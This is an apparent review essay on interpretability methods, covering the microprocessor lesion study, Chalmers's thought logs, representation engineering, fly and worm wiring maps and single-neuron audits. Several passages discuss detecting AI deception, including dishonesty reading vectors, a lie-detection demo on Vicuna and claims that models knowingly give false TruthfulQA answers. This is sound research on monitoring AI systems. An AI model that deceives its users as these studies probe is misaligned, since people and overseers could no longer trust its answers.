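In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a microprocessor, which engineers already understand. If the methods worked, they should have led towards the explanation that engineering students learn.

The system was the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors, which are electronic switches. Another team had photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how all the transistors connect, which made it possible to simulate the whole chip. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as a brain and three games it ran, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

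"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports a lesion study on a simulated microprocessor running three video games. The researchers disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling one of the others sometimes stopped just one game. By the usual logic of lesion studies, a transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong might be a "Donkey Kong transistor".

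This conclusion would be wrong because no transistor on the chip is specialized for Donkey Kong. Each one helps carry out a simple function, such as adding binary digits. A game that uses that function in a particular way when it starts will fail without the transistor, and a fourth game that nobody tested might fail too.

Recording the transistors' activity was misleading too. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose switching rates depended strongly on the brightness of the most recent pixel on the screen, but none of the five they show was directly related to that brightness.

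Both results matter for the study of neurons. Researchers often describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it most, and the same method could lead someone to label a transistor a "brightness transistor". The *Neuron Persona Library* changed neurons one at a time, much as the lesion study did with transistors. If a model calls itself a human when experimenters change one neuron, that neuron may have no more to do with identity than the transistor had to do with Donkey Kong.

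The chip study showed a failure of particular methods, though, not of low-level knowledge itself. Jonas and Kording say they could not have done the study without the map of the chip's wiring. They also think the lesion study could have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation instead of starting a whole game. Researchers can come closer to this with a language model by giving it thousands of prompts that differ in only one respect.

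The explanation they wanted the methods to recover has several levels. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form part of a unit that does arithmetic. The chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory and uses units like this one to carry it out. This explanation ignores most individual transistors but explains how each level produces the next.

The study doesn't show that higher-level methods work better, either. Jonas and Kording also searched for patterns across all the transistors at once. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. Both signals matter to how the chip works, but the researchers learned little from finding them about how it processes information.

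### Beliefs and goals

Many AI safety questions are about what a system is trying to do and what it takes to be true. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that interpretability should therefore give answers in terms of propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a claim, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or thinking it 25% likely.

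Chalmers, a philosopher, proposes a "thought log" that would list a system's attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess program's log begins with the goal of winning the game. It then records a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, followed by the goal of making that move and then the move itself. Someone who read the log would know why the program moved its queen and what would probably have led it to choose a different move.

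A complete log of a system's attitudes would be impossible because there may be infinitely many of them. If a system believes that Paris is in France, it arguably also believes that either Paris is in France or pigs can fly. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most important ones. An extended log could give the system's reasons for each attitude and the internal mechanism responsible for it.

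He does not think a list of active concepts would be enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Knowing the full claim would not be enough either, because a system that represents the claim that banks often deny loans to a certain group might believe it, suppose it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal.

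By this standard, current methods provide only parts of a log. Sparse autoencoders can produce a long list of features that nobody chose in advance, but most of them represent concepts at best. Probes can test whether a network represents a particular claim, but researchers normally have to train a separate probe for each claim and know when that claim is true.

Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues that goes somewhat further. They trained one probe to find people's names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to work out which name the model had linked with which country. Together the probes could recover claims such as "Greg lives in Italy". Researchers must still choose the types of concept beforehand, and the method detects something like belief but not goals.

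One objection is that AI systems may not have minds and so may not believe or want anything. Chalmers replies that we can use less demanding notions of belief and desire. For example, we can say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70 without claiming that it has a mind. He also accepts that "belief" and "desire" may be too crude for AI systems and that researchers may have to develop better categories. This partly answers Cammarata's worry that concepts such as "deception" hide finer structure, but researchers may need to examine the mechanisms to find out which categories are better.

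Chalmers's proposal competes less directly with low-level explanation than it seems to. The thought log takes the facts about a system's computation, including its weights and activations, as input. Chalmers also describes himself as a pluralist about explanation and says that an explanation in terms of the algorithm will often predict behaviour better. But he claims that such an explanation may be too hard for people to follow and may miss generalizations, and that we won't learn from it why the system acted as it did.

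To produce the log, someone has to decide which computational facts would show that a system has a particular goal. Chalmers draws on two philosophical ideas, that an internal state represents whatever it reliably carries information about and that its content depends on how the system uses it. A state that is active whenever a prompt mentions cats may represent cats, and the case is stronger if strengthening the state makes the model talk about cats. Researchers need to check both what activates a state and what the state does, because the inputs alone were misleading for the "John" neuron in Llama.

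### Representation engineering

Representation engineering is a research programme that studies high-level concepts directly, without first working out what each neuron does. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named it and set out its basic methods in *Representation Engineering*. Hendrycks, a co-author of that paper, and Hiscott recommend it as an alternative to explaining networks from the bottom up. To support their approach, Zou and colleagues cite Anderson's essay and draw on a view in neuroscience that explains thought through patterns of activity across populations of neurons, instead of through connections between individual ones.

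The method has four steps:

1. Choose a concept or a kind of behaviour, such as honesty.
2. Give the model pairs of prompts that are alike except for that concept. One prompt might tell the model to answer honestly and the other to answer dishonestly, with the same question and the same answer text in both.
3. Record the model's activations for both prompts, subtract one set from the other, and find the main direction in which the differences lie.
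4. Use that direction to measure the concept in new text, or change the activations along it and see how the model's behaviour changes.

To see why the subtraction helps, suppose the stream has only two numbers. A pair of prompts about cooking gives (3, 1) for honesty and (1, 1) for dishonesty, and a pair about law gives (2, 4) and (0, 4). The second number depends only on the topic, so it cancels when we subtract. Both differences are (2, 0), so the direction for honesty is (1, 0).

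The differences between real activations don't line up this neatly, so Zou and colleagues use principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They call the result a reading vector and report that 5 to 128 examples are usually enough to find one.

To measure honesty in a new activation, they take its dot product with the reading vector. For an activation of (2.5, 3), the score is 2.5. To make the model more honest, they can add the vector, which gives (3.5, 3). They can also remove the concept by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along the vector:

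new activation = R − (R·v / ‖v‖²) × v

Here R is the original activation, v is the reading vector and ‖v‖ is its length. In the example, this leaves (0, 3).

Adding the same vector every time ignores what each prompt requires. Zou and colleagues found that a contrast vector is considerably stronger. They compute it by running the current input with both the honest and the dishonest prompt and taking the difference between the two runs. This takes more computation, so they also trained small additions to the model's weights that produce a similar effect without the extra runs.

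Zou and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence for a reading vector. Researchers can check whether it predicts the concept in new examples, which shows only a correlation, and whether strengthening or suppressing it changes the model's behaviour. They can also remove it to see whether performance falls, then restore it to see whether performance recovers. Zou and colleagues rely mostly on the first two, so they have less evidence about whether their vectors are necessary or sufficient for the behaviour.

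One demonstration measured dishonesty token by token as the model Vicuna-33B answered questions. The scores were higher when the model denied killing someone than when it admitted copying homework. A working lie detector would produce this result, but the difference in topic could also explain it. The comparison would be more convincing if the model had lied and told the truth about the same thing.

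Zou and colleagues also applied the method to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On average, three Llama 2 chat models gave the correct answer the highest probability only 32% of the time. Choosing answers with a truthfulness direction instead raised accuracy to between 57% and 61%. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models often know the right answer and dishonestly give another. The improvement is good evidence that the activations contain information about which answer is correct. But a popular misconception may get a high probability just because people often write it, so to support their conclusion, they would also need evidence that the models treat the correct answer as true.

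Chalmers's objection to lists of concepts applies here too. A high dishonesty score doesn't show which claim the model represents as false, what the model would gain if the user believed it, or whether a single mechanism produces all the high scores.

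## The case for low-level knowledge as an aid to experiments

To find out whether a single mechanism produces all of a model's dishonest answers, a researcher has to choose some of its components, change them and see what happens. Knowing what the components do would help, even if that knowledge didn't explain dishonesty. The scaffold argument generalizes from cases like this to claim that low-level knowledge can be valuable without explaining a capacity, because it makes experiments on that capacity possible or better.

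Suppose researchers want to know how a language model plans a rhyme, and they have a map of the model that describes what activates each neuron, what the neuron adds to the residual stream and which later neurons it affects. If 40 neurons out of several hundred thousand add words that rhyme with "June", the researchers can begin with those. The map also shows them where to intervene. Removing a whole layer might stop the model from rhyming, but it would probably damage its grammar too, whereas suppressing the few neurons that add "moon" might change only the rhyme.

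The map can also rule hypotheses out. Suppose someone proposes that neuron A opens the gate of neuron B in a later layer. Leaving aside the rescaling of the stream, A's direct effect on B's gate is

change in B's gate·x = A's activation × (A's out · B's gate)

If A's output vector is (0, 1) and B's gate vector is (1, 0), their dot product is zero, so A can't open B's gate directly, however active A is. Any influence A has on the gate must pass through other components, and the researchers would know to look for them.

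Finally, the map gives researchers a baseline, without which they would have no reason to find a neuron's activity surprising. If a neuron becomes strongly active during a recipe when its description implies that it will stay inactive, they have found something to investigate.

This is a more modest claim than the bottom-up view, but it could still be wrong. It is true only if low-level knowledge improves experiments enough to justify the work of acquiring it.

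### The argument in the debate about neurons

Parts of this argument are easier to find than a full statement of it. Cammarata comes close when he concludes that, at a minimum, a network's own mechanisms belong in the toolkit. According to the blogger thezvi, who reviewed the reactions to Cammarata's essay in October 2026, Cammarata also thinks it is easier to fill in the whole map first and measure something such as deception afterwards. This makes the map preparation for later measurements, but Cammarata also hopes it will supply most of the understanding researchers need, which the scaffold argument doesn't require.

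Thezvi's view is closer to the scaffold argument. He thinks the essay guides researchers on some useful tasks and makes others look easier, but does not show that anyone will solve interpretability soon.

Some of the work that followed the essay produced material that a scaffold would need. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in ordinary language. Another model then used each description to judge whether the neuron would activate in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. The descriptions could also be used to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Experimenters can therefore write a passage that activates the neuron they want to study, instead of having to find one.

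Even 95% accuracy may be too low for a useful baseline. If the same error rate applied to 10,000 neurons in one passage, the predictions for about 500 would be wrong even when nothing unusual was happening. A single wrong prediction would therefore mean very little, and researchers would have to look for errors that recur or that occur together in connected neurons.

Researchers are similarly limited in how precisely they can intervene. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these neurons represent concepts related to that fact. A map might therefore give an experimenter many places to intervene rather than one.

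### The wiring of a worm

Neuroscientists have had longer to learn what a complete map is useful for. In 1986, White and colleagues published *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, which describes the wiring of a roundworm about a millimetre long. They traced the worm's 302 neurons through electron-microscope photographs of very thin slices and found about 5,000 chemical synapses, the junctions where one neuron releases a chemical that affects another.

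He and colleagues note that this map wasn't enough by itself to describe how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. The photographs show where two neurons meet, but not how strongly one affects the other, and often not whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory. Chemicals in the worm's body can also change how the same circuit behaves.

However, the wiring did help researchers explain particular behaviours. A worm moves backwards when something touches its head and forwards when something touches its tail. Chalfie and colleagues, who included the team that made the map, studied these responses in *The Neural Circuit for Touch Sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans* (1985). From the connections, they identified 85 neurons that could be involved: six touch receptors, five pairs of interneurons (which link other neurons) and 69 motor neurons. They then killed the cells that would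 have developed into particular neurons with a laser, and tested how the worms responded to touch without those neurons. They found that touches to the head and to the tail work through different interneurons.

This is what the scaffold argument predicts. The researchers already knew that worms retreat from a touch. Knowing the wiring would not have been enough to establish which neurons were responsible, but it reduced the candidates from 302 to 85 and helped the researchers choose which ones to kill.

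Researchers already know the strength and sign of every connection in an artificial network, at least in openly released language models, but they still can't explain most of what these models do. They need more than a complete wiring diagram. Most of the work in making a map is describing what each neuron does, so the case for making one depends on how useful those descriptions are.

### Two models of the fly

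Two studies in *Nature* in 2024 got more out of a wiring diagram by turning it into a working model whose predictions could fail.

Shiu and colleagues simulated the central brain of an adult fruit fly in *A Drosophila Computational Brain Model Reveals Sensorimotor Processing*. The wiring they used contains more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has accumulated and fires if the total passes a threshold. They gave every synapse in the brain the same basic strength, w, so that

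effect of neuron A on neuron B = number of synapses from A to B × sign × w

The sign is positive if A excites other neurons and negative if it inhibits them. The researchers inferred which it does from the chemical A probably releases. If A excites B through 30 synapses and C inhibits B through 10, one pulse from each changes B's total by 30w − 10w = 20w.

The model leaves out a great deal. Its simulated neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and it ignores hormones and direct electrical connections between cells. It can't represent hunger, for example, so it can't predict that a hungry fly and a well-fed one will respond differently to the same drop of sugar.

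The researchers stimulated the model's neurons that detect sugar or water and recorded which other neurons fired. The model accurately predicted which neurons respond to these tastes in real flies and which ones a fly needs to begin feeding. They also stimulated neurons in the brain's feeding region to see which would make motor neurons fire, then checked these predictions by switching on neurons in living flies with light and observing the flies' behaviour. They applied the same model to grooming, where stimulating touch-sensitive neurons activated the small circuit of cells for cleaning the antennae.

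Lappalainen and colleagues wanted to know how far knowing the wiring can make up for missing information about individual neurons. In *Connectome-Constrained Networks Predict Neural Activity across the Fly Visual System*, they built an artificial network with the measured connections of 64 types of cell in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They didn't know how quickly each type of cell responds or how strong its synapses are, so they trained the network to detect motion in video, adjusting only these values.

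Knowing the wiring greatly reduced the number of values to learn. With more than 45,000 neurons, the model would have about 2 billion possible connections if any neuron could connect to any other. Because cells of the same type shared their values, Lappalainen and colleagues had only 734 numbers to learn. They trained 50 versions, since different values might solve the same task, and compared the models' activity with recordings of real neurons. The predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

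Both studies support the scaffold argument, and the second better illustrates how a map can constrain hypotheses. But neither team worked from the wiring alone. Shiu and colleagues had to know which cells detect sugar and which ones move the mouthparts. Lappalainen and colleagues had to assume that the circuit's function is to detect motion, which in Marr's terms is a claim at the computational level. If they had trained their model to recognize flowers, the same wiring might have led to quite different predictions.

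Lappalainen and colleagues also found that their strategy is more likely to work when neurons have few connections. Most neurons in a brain have few, but every MLP neuron in a transformer can read from the whole residual stream. Artificial networks may be sparse in a different sense. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a recent Qwen model, its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that relatively few neurons matter much for any one token. But different neurons may matter for the next token, whereas the fly's connections stay much the same from one moment to the next.

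The fly's wiring is far too detailed for anyone to take in, but it can still serve as a scaffold for experiments because researchers can search it or run it without understanding all of it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, warn that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world and "thus of little use". Their warning is about what a theory of how networks learn should leave out, and it seems right for a theory, but a scaffold can keep that detail. They expect their theory and mechanistic interpretability to support each other, much as physics and biology do.

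### Starting from the behaviour

The fly researchers needed to know about feeding and motion first, which fits an account of mechanisms accepted by many philosophers who study explanation in the life sciences. On this account, a mechanism is a set of parts whose organized activities produce some phenomenon, so researchers can't tell which parts belong to the mechanism until someone has said what the phenomenon is.

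*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) applies this account to neural networks and describes three activities that researchers repeat and combine. In decomposition, they break a capacity down into simpler functions. For example, planning a rhyme might consist of finding candidate words, settling on one and choosing earlier words that lead up to it. In localization, they assign each function to a part of the network. In recomposition, they rebuild the system from what they have learned, as Olah and colleagues did when they set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand.

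A map of neurons mainly helps with localization. It may also show that researchers decomposed the task incorrectly, for example if no part of the network selects a single word and several candidates remain active until the end of the line. But researchers need a decomposition to start with, and they usually get it by thinking about the task.

The curve detectors also show how much experimental work a single description can require. Kästner and Crook point out that neurons which respond to photographs of curves might only detect a limited set of curved objects. To rule this out, the researchers who studied the detectors drew artificial curves and found that the neurons responded regardless of the curves' colour or whether they were filled in. Although the circuit has about 50,000 parameters over five layers, they could explain its algorithm in a few sentences.

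Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think that interpretability researchers make too little use of models' behaviour. Many algorithms can solve the same task, but they often fail in different ways, so a model's failures can help show which one it uses. For example, a model that chooses its rhyme in advance might write an awkward line to reach that word, while one that improvises would be more likely to write a natural line and then fail to find a rhyme. Researchers who collected such failures before examining the model's internals would know which mechanism to expect.

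Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one correct set of parts. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple step in a circuit, or can explain the firing in terms of channels that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. Both accounts describe mechanisms, and neither is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues therefore reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist.

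This argument defends low-level research against one criticism but gives neurons no special status. Sparse autoencoders trained with different settings can split what looked like one feature into several, and researchers often treat this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues think there may be no single true set, and that researchers should judge each way of dividing up a network by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention. By that standard, a map of neurons might be the most useful for one experiment, and a map of features or attention heads for another.

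He and colleagues argue more strongly for starting from the top. They repeat Marr's advice that to understand how birds fly, one should begin with aerodynamics, not the material of feathers. They add that no one could discover a rule of flocking, such as "steer to the average heading of your neighbours", by studying one bird. Both points are about where an explanation should begin, but an experimenter who wants to test an aerodynamic theory on a live bird still has to know which feathers to trim.

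They use deception to show how the levels fit together. At the computational level, researchers would ask what counts as lying for an AI system and what purpose it serves in the model's behaviour. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the truth and its intention to deceive, and how it combines the two. At the implementation level, they would look for the circuits responsible. He and his colleagues think that most interpretability research has concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational questions. If so, better maps of neurons may not be what research on deception most needs now.

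### Parts that are easy to see

A low-level description can also mislead researchers, because they will tend to study whatever it shows most clearly. In the work by Tigges and colleagues, the more strongly a neuron activates, the more precisely they can describe what it does. Their results suggest that strong activations also matter most to the model's performance. But this is true on average, and a particular capacity might be an exception. If a model used weak activations for a task that came up in one token out of a thousand, losing them could double the loss on those tokens while raising the average loss by only about 0.1%.

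A related problem is that a neuron's label can hide some of what it does. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to stories about other voyages and about steam engines. One tool used only the preceding text, so it listed unrelated functions for the neuron, which was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. A researcher who wanted to know how the model predicts "boat" could easily overlook a neuron labeled "Titanic". In the microprocessor study, transistors that seemed to track screen brightness would have misled researchers in much the same way.

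Researchers can check for this by suppressing all the neurons that the map links to rhyming and seeing whether the model still plans its rhymes. If it does, either the map has missed something or other components have taken over. They can also test a random sample of neurons whose labels have nothing to do with rhyme. These checks work best for capacities that researchers already know how to measure. They help less with Nanda's worry about neurons that matter only in combination, because there are too many combinations to test.

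Higher-level tools have blind spots too. For example, a probe can miss kinds of deception that were absent from its training examples. Having both low-level and higher-level tools is therefore useful, provided they make different errors. A probe and a set of neuron descriptions might well make the same errors if the same model wrote the descriptions and the probe's training examples.

### Cheaper experiments

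Even an accurate map may not be worth making if a simpler experiment would answer the same question. For example, a researcher could find roughly where a model stores its planned rhyme by swapping activations between two prompts, one layer at a time, and checking which swaps change the rhyme. This requires no knowledge of individual neurons. Under the problem-first approach of Nanda and colleagues, researchers would make a detailed map only after simpler methods had failed.

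Kästner and Crook accept that the mechanistic approach may take considerably more time and labour than methods designed for a single question. They think the extra work is worthwhile because it reveals failures that ordinary testing would miss. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes this mistake easy to explain and predict.

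The example can support either side. Anyone who suspects that written labels might fool CLIP can test this with pen and paper, and knowing about the neurons adds nothing to that test. But knowing about them gives people a reason to suspect the problem in the first place. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have led anyone to foresee it, and they ask readers to imagine a similar weakness in an airport system that scans for weapons. So low-level knowledge may be most useful when researchers don't yet know which experiment to run, since a simple experiment will often be enough once they have a specific hypothesis.

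Whether the map saves time overall also depends on how many experiments use it. If it takes 10,000 hours to make and saves 20 hours per experiment, it saves time overall only after 500 experiments. AI agents could make the map much faster to produce, although someone would still have to check their work.

Researchers have been able to use the worm's map for decades because nearly all worms of the same sex have the same neurons with much the same connections. A language model may have a successor with different weights within months. Unless researchers can carry descriptions over from one model to the next, they will have to make a new map each time, and to justify that work they will have to run all 500 experiments on the same model before people lose interest in it.

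## Are single neurons intelligible?

A neuron could count as intelligible because it has one recognizable meaning, or because a short description predicts its activations. A neuron can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Researchers used different tests in 2023 and 2026, which partly explains why their results differ so much.

### The results from 2023

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project that generated the explanations, says this was the project's most generous measure.

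It was still a demanding one. Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 10, 1, 1 and 0, and an explanation correctly tells us that the first three tokens activate it, but not how strongly. The best we can do is to predict 4 for each of those three, which is their average, and 0 for the last. The mean of all four activations is 3, so

variation captured = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean) = 1 − 54/66 ≈ 18%

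An explanation can therefore pick out exactly the right tokens and still fall far short of 50%.

The other well-known result came from Bricken and colleagues' *Towards Monosemanticity*, which studied a small one-layer language model. A rater scored the model's neurons on a rubric that went up to 14. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

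Neither result could distinguish neurons that have no single meaning from neurons whose meaning the rater or GPT-4 had failed to find. Cammarata now thinks that such failures were common, and that he made one himself.

### The cat and car neuron

In a passage quoted by thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes opening the grid of images that activate the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. He had seen the grid hundreds of times but had never spent a few seconds wondering what one thing the images might have in common. When he did, he noticed the V shape almost at once. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle.

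Any two pictures have something in common, so a property that cats and cars share proves little. The other things that activate the neuron are better evidence. According to Cammarata, the neuron responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Someone who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would probably have expected a dobermann to activate it more than a pool table.

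But the V shape may not be the whole description. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. Researchers could check whether a V alone is enough by showing the network plain drawings of V shapes, much as others tested the curve detectors with artificial curves. If a cat activated the neuron more than an equally sharp V on a blank background, both the old and new descriptions would be partly right.

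The mistake seems to have come from describing neurons with nouns. Cammarata has since found more than a hundred neurons in Inception v1 that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. As far as he knows, nobody had noticed them before. When he can't understand a neuron, he asks himself how he would describe it without using groups of nouns.

Some neurons in language models also look like arbitrary mixtures until someone examines the text more closely. In another passage quoted by thezvi, Cammarata describes a neuron that mostly activated on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture until he decoded the addresses and found words with "pr" in them. Translating the Bengali led back to "pr" as well. This example is more convincing than the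 V shape because decoding an address leaves much less room for interpretation than looking at a picture does.

A neuron with one meaning may still need a long description. In one of Cammarata's examples, also quoted by thezvi, a neuron tracks the feeling of being proved right when something cheap outperforms a more expensive rival. Few people would have thought to look for that concept. Cammarata says that neurons for a feeling or social cue like this are among the most common he and his colleagues have found.

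### Recursive generalization

Many neurons respond to several things that no single phrase covers. Cammarata explains most of them by recursive generalization, the process by which one neuron went from responding to "iy" to responding to "do it yourself". The idea first appeared in a subsection of a 2021 paper he worked on. He has since watched neurons change during training and says the idea holds up everywhere he has looked.

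If superposition is right, a network with too few neurons should represent unrelated things with the same neuron, whereas if Cammarata is right about recursive generalization, its neurons should cover broader categories.

He tested this by training improved versions of Inception v1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller networks, a single neuron detected many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. He found the networks broadly legible at every size.

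He also found that the architecture makes a big difference. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1 were easy to interpret. After he changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, keeping the training data and size the same, 99% to 100% of them were. When he retrained the original architecture and tracked its least legible neurons, he found that they were starting to respond to new things that were sensibly related to what they already responded to.

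This is strong evidence that Inception v1 didn't need superposition, provided that other people agree with Cammarata about which neurons are legible. It is weaker evidence about language models. An image classifier has to distinguish a fixed set of categories, while a language model has to deal with almost anything people write about, so a language model may run short of neurons even if Inception v1 didn't.

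### Why 1.7%, 70% and 90% are not one scale

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of the model's neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

A gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so researchers can describe each end of its range, or pole, separately. For the cat and car neuron, the two descriptions would be opposites, pointed and rounded. But a neuron could also have unrelated functions at its two poles. An audit of poles would count this as two successes, so every pole could pass even if many neurons had two functions.

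The share of intelligible neurons may also be lower than the share of intelligible poles. If 90% of poles have one main job, independently of the neuron's other pole, then both poles meet that standard in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons.

Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and concluded that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning.

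| Share | Model | What they counted | What a neuron or pole had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | Have a short explanation from GPT-4 that captures over half of the variation in its activation |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | 500 neurons | Have one main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | Have one main job, often with small related offshoots |

The first two figures describe the same network, so the neurons can't have become more intelligible. The explainers improved, but the requirement also became easier to meet. The neuron with activations of 10, 1, 1 and 0 could have one main meaning and still fail the 2023 test. Chance doesn't explain the difference, since a random sample of 500 should be accurate to within about 4 percentage points.

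The 70% and 90% figures also differ in model and unit. GPT-2 XL has an older type of neuron whose negative activations are always close to zero, so each neuron has only one pole worth describing. Thezvi rightly warns that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not like-for-like. Researchers could measure progress properly by applying the 2023 test to Qwen3-32B with today's explanations, or the 2026 audit to both models.

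### The November study

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a more systematic study in November 2026. They considered three ways neurons might be too difficult to study. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, so that only clusters of neurons or directions across many of them were meaningful. Each neuron might respond strongly to too wide a range of inputs for a short description to cover. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron activates and how strongly.

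They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer divides its MLP neurons into groups called experts and uses only some experts for each token.

Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. This fits their finding that most of a neuron's influence on later parts of the network comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

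In a model with as many neurons as GPT-2 XL, 7.8% would still be almost 24,000 activations for each token, far more than anyone could follow. Researchers can use the result to choose which activations to study first, but they would need another way to narrow these down further.

Next, Tigges and colleagues asked how many functions each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later neurons use its output, then grouped similar patterns into what they call modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The others had only a few important modes. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

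The number of modes a neuron has can differ from the number of topics it responds to. The "John" neuron in Llama responds to two unrelated topics, but later neurons might use its output in the same way for both, so Tigges and colleagues treat the meaning of the text that activates a neuron as secondary.

Finally, they tested the descriptions that AI agents had written. The judge model was 95% accurate, but the test was fairly easy because it used random text for comparison, and a passage about the Titanic has little in common with most other passages. Telling it apart from a passage about the Lusitania would be harder.

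An accuracy of 95% can also be misleading when a neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron activates in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but it would also wrongly pick out 4,995 of the other 99,900. Fewer than 2% of the passages it picked would activate the neuron.

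The simulation test was more demanding because the description had to get the strength of the activation roughly right as well as the topic. A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token, where activations were high. Removing the neuron raised the loss, and these predictions recovered 73% of the increase that could be recovered. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was recoverable, a typical simulation would recover about 0.006. This is the best evidence in the study that the descriptions capture what neurons do when they are strongly active.

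Text written from these descriptions strongly activates the neurons, so the descriptions identify something that drives them, but an incomplete description could also pass this test. A writer who knew only that a neuron responds to the Titanic could probably activate it very strongly without learning that it also predicts the word "boat".

### What neurons write

Researchers can get some idea of how a neuron affects the model's predictions without running the model on any text. They multiply the neuron's output vector by the matrix the model applies after its last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. If "John" scores 6 and every other token scores close to 0, the neuron makes "John" more likely when its activation is positive and less likely when it is negative.

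This would have shown what the two uses of the "John" neuron have in common. But the scores are based on the assumption that the neuron's output reaches the end of the model more or less unchanged. A neuron in an early layer may mainly affect later neurons, and then its scores may mean very little.

Many neurons write a concept closely related to the one they read. In all 12 language models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, a large proportion of neurons were what they call input manipulators, which change the concept they detect. One short label can describe both what such a neuron reads and what it writes, if it includes the direction of the change. "Review" alone would be incomplete because one neuron might strengthen the prediction of "review" while another weakens it.

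### Small circuits of neurons

Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons a model needs for a task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the next verb should be "have" rather than "has". They measured the model's preference as its score for the correct verb minus its score for the other form.

For each of four types of sentence, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the preference. They kept the neurons with the largest contributions as the circuit, set the others to their average activations, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. Their main measure was

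faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − baseline) / (preference of the whole model − baseline)

where the baseline is the preference when every neuron is at its average. If the whole model has a preference of 4, the baseline is 0.5 and the circuit alone gives 3.8, faithfulness is 3.3/3.5, or about 94%. They also did the reverse, setting the circuit to its averages and leaving everything else alone. A good circuit should then leave almost no preference behind.

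Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to get nearly perfect results on both measures, about as few as the autoencoder features they used for comparison. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had used the MLP's output, which adds together the contributions of all its neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's contribution then closed the remaining gap.

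They think the activations work better because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. This encourages the network's computations to line up with individual neurons, while nothing similar encourages them to line up with individual entries of the summed output.

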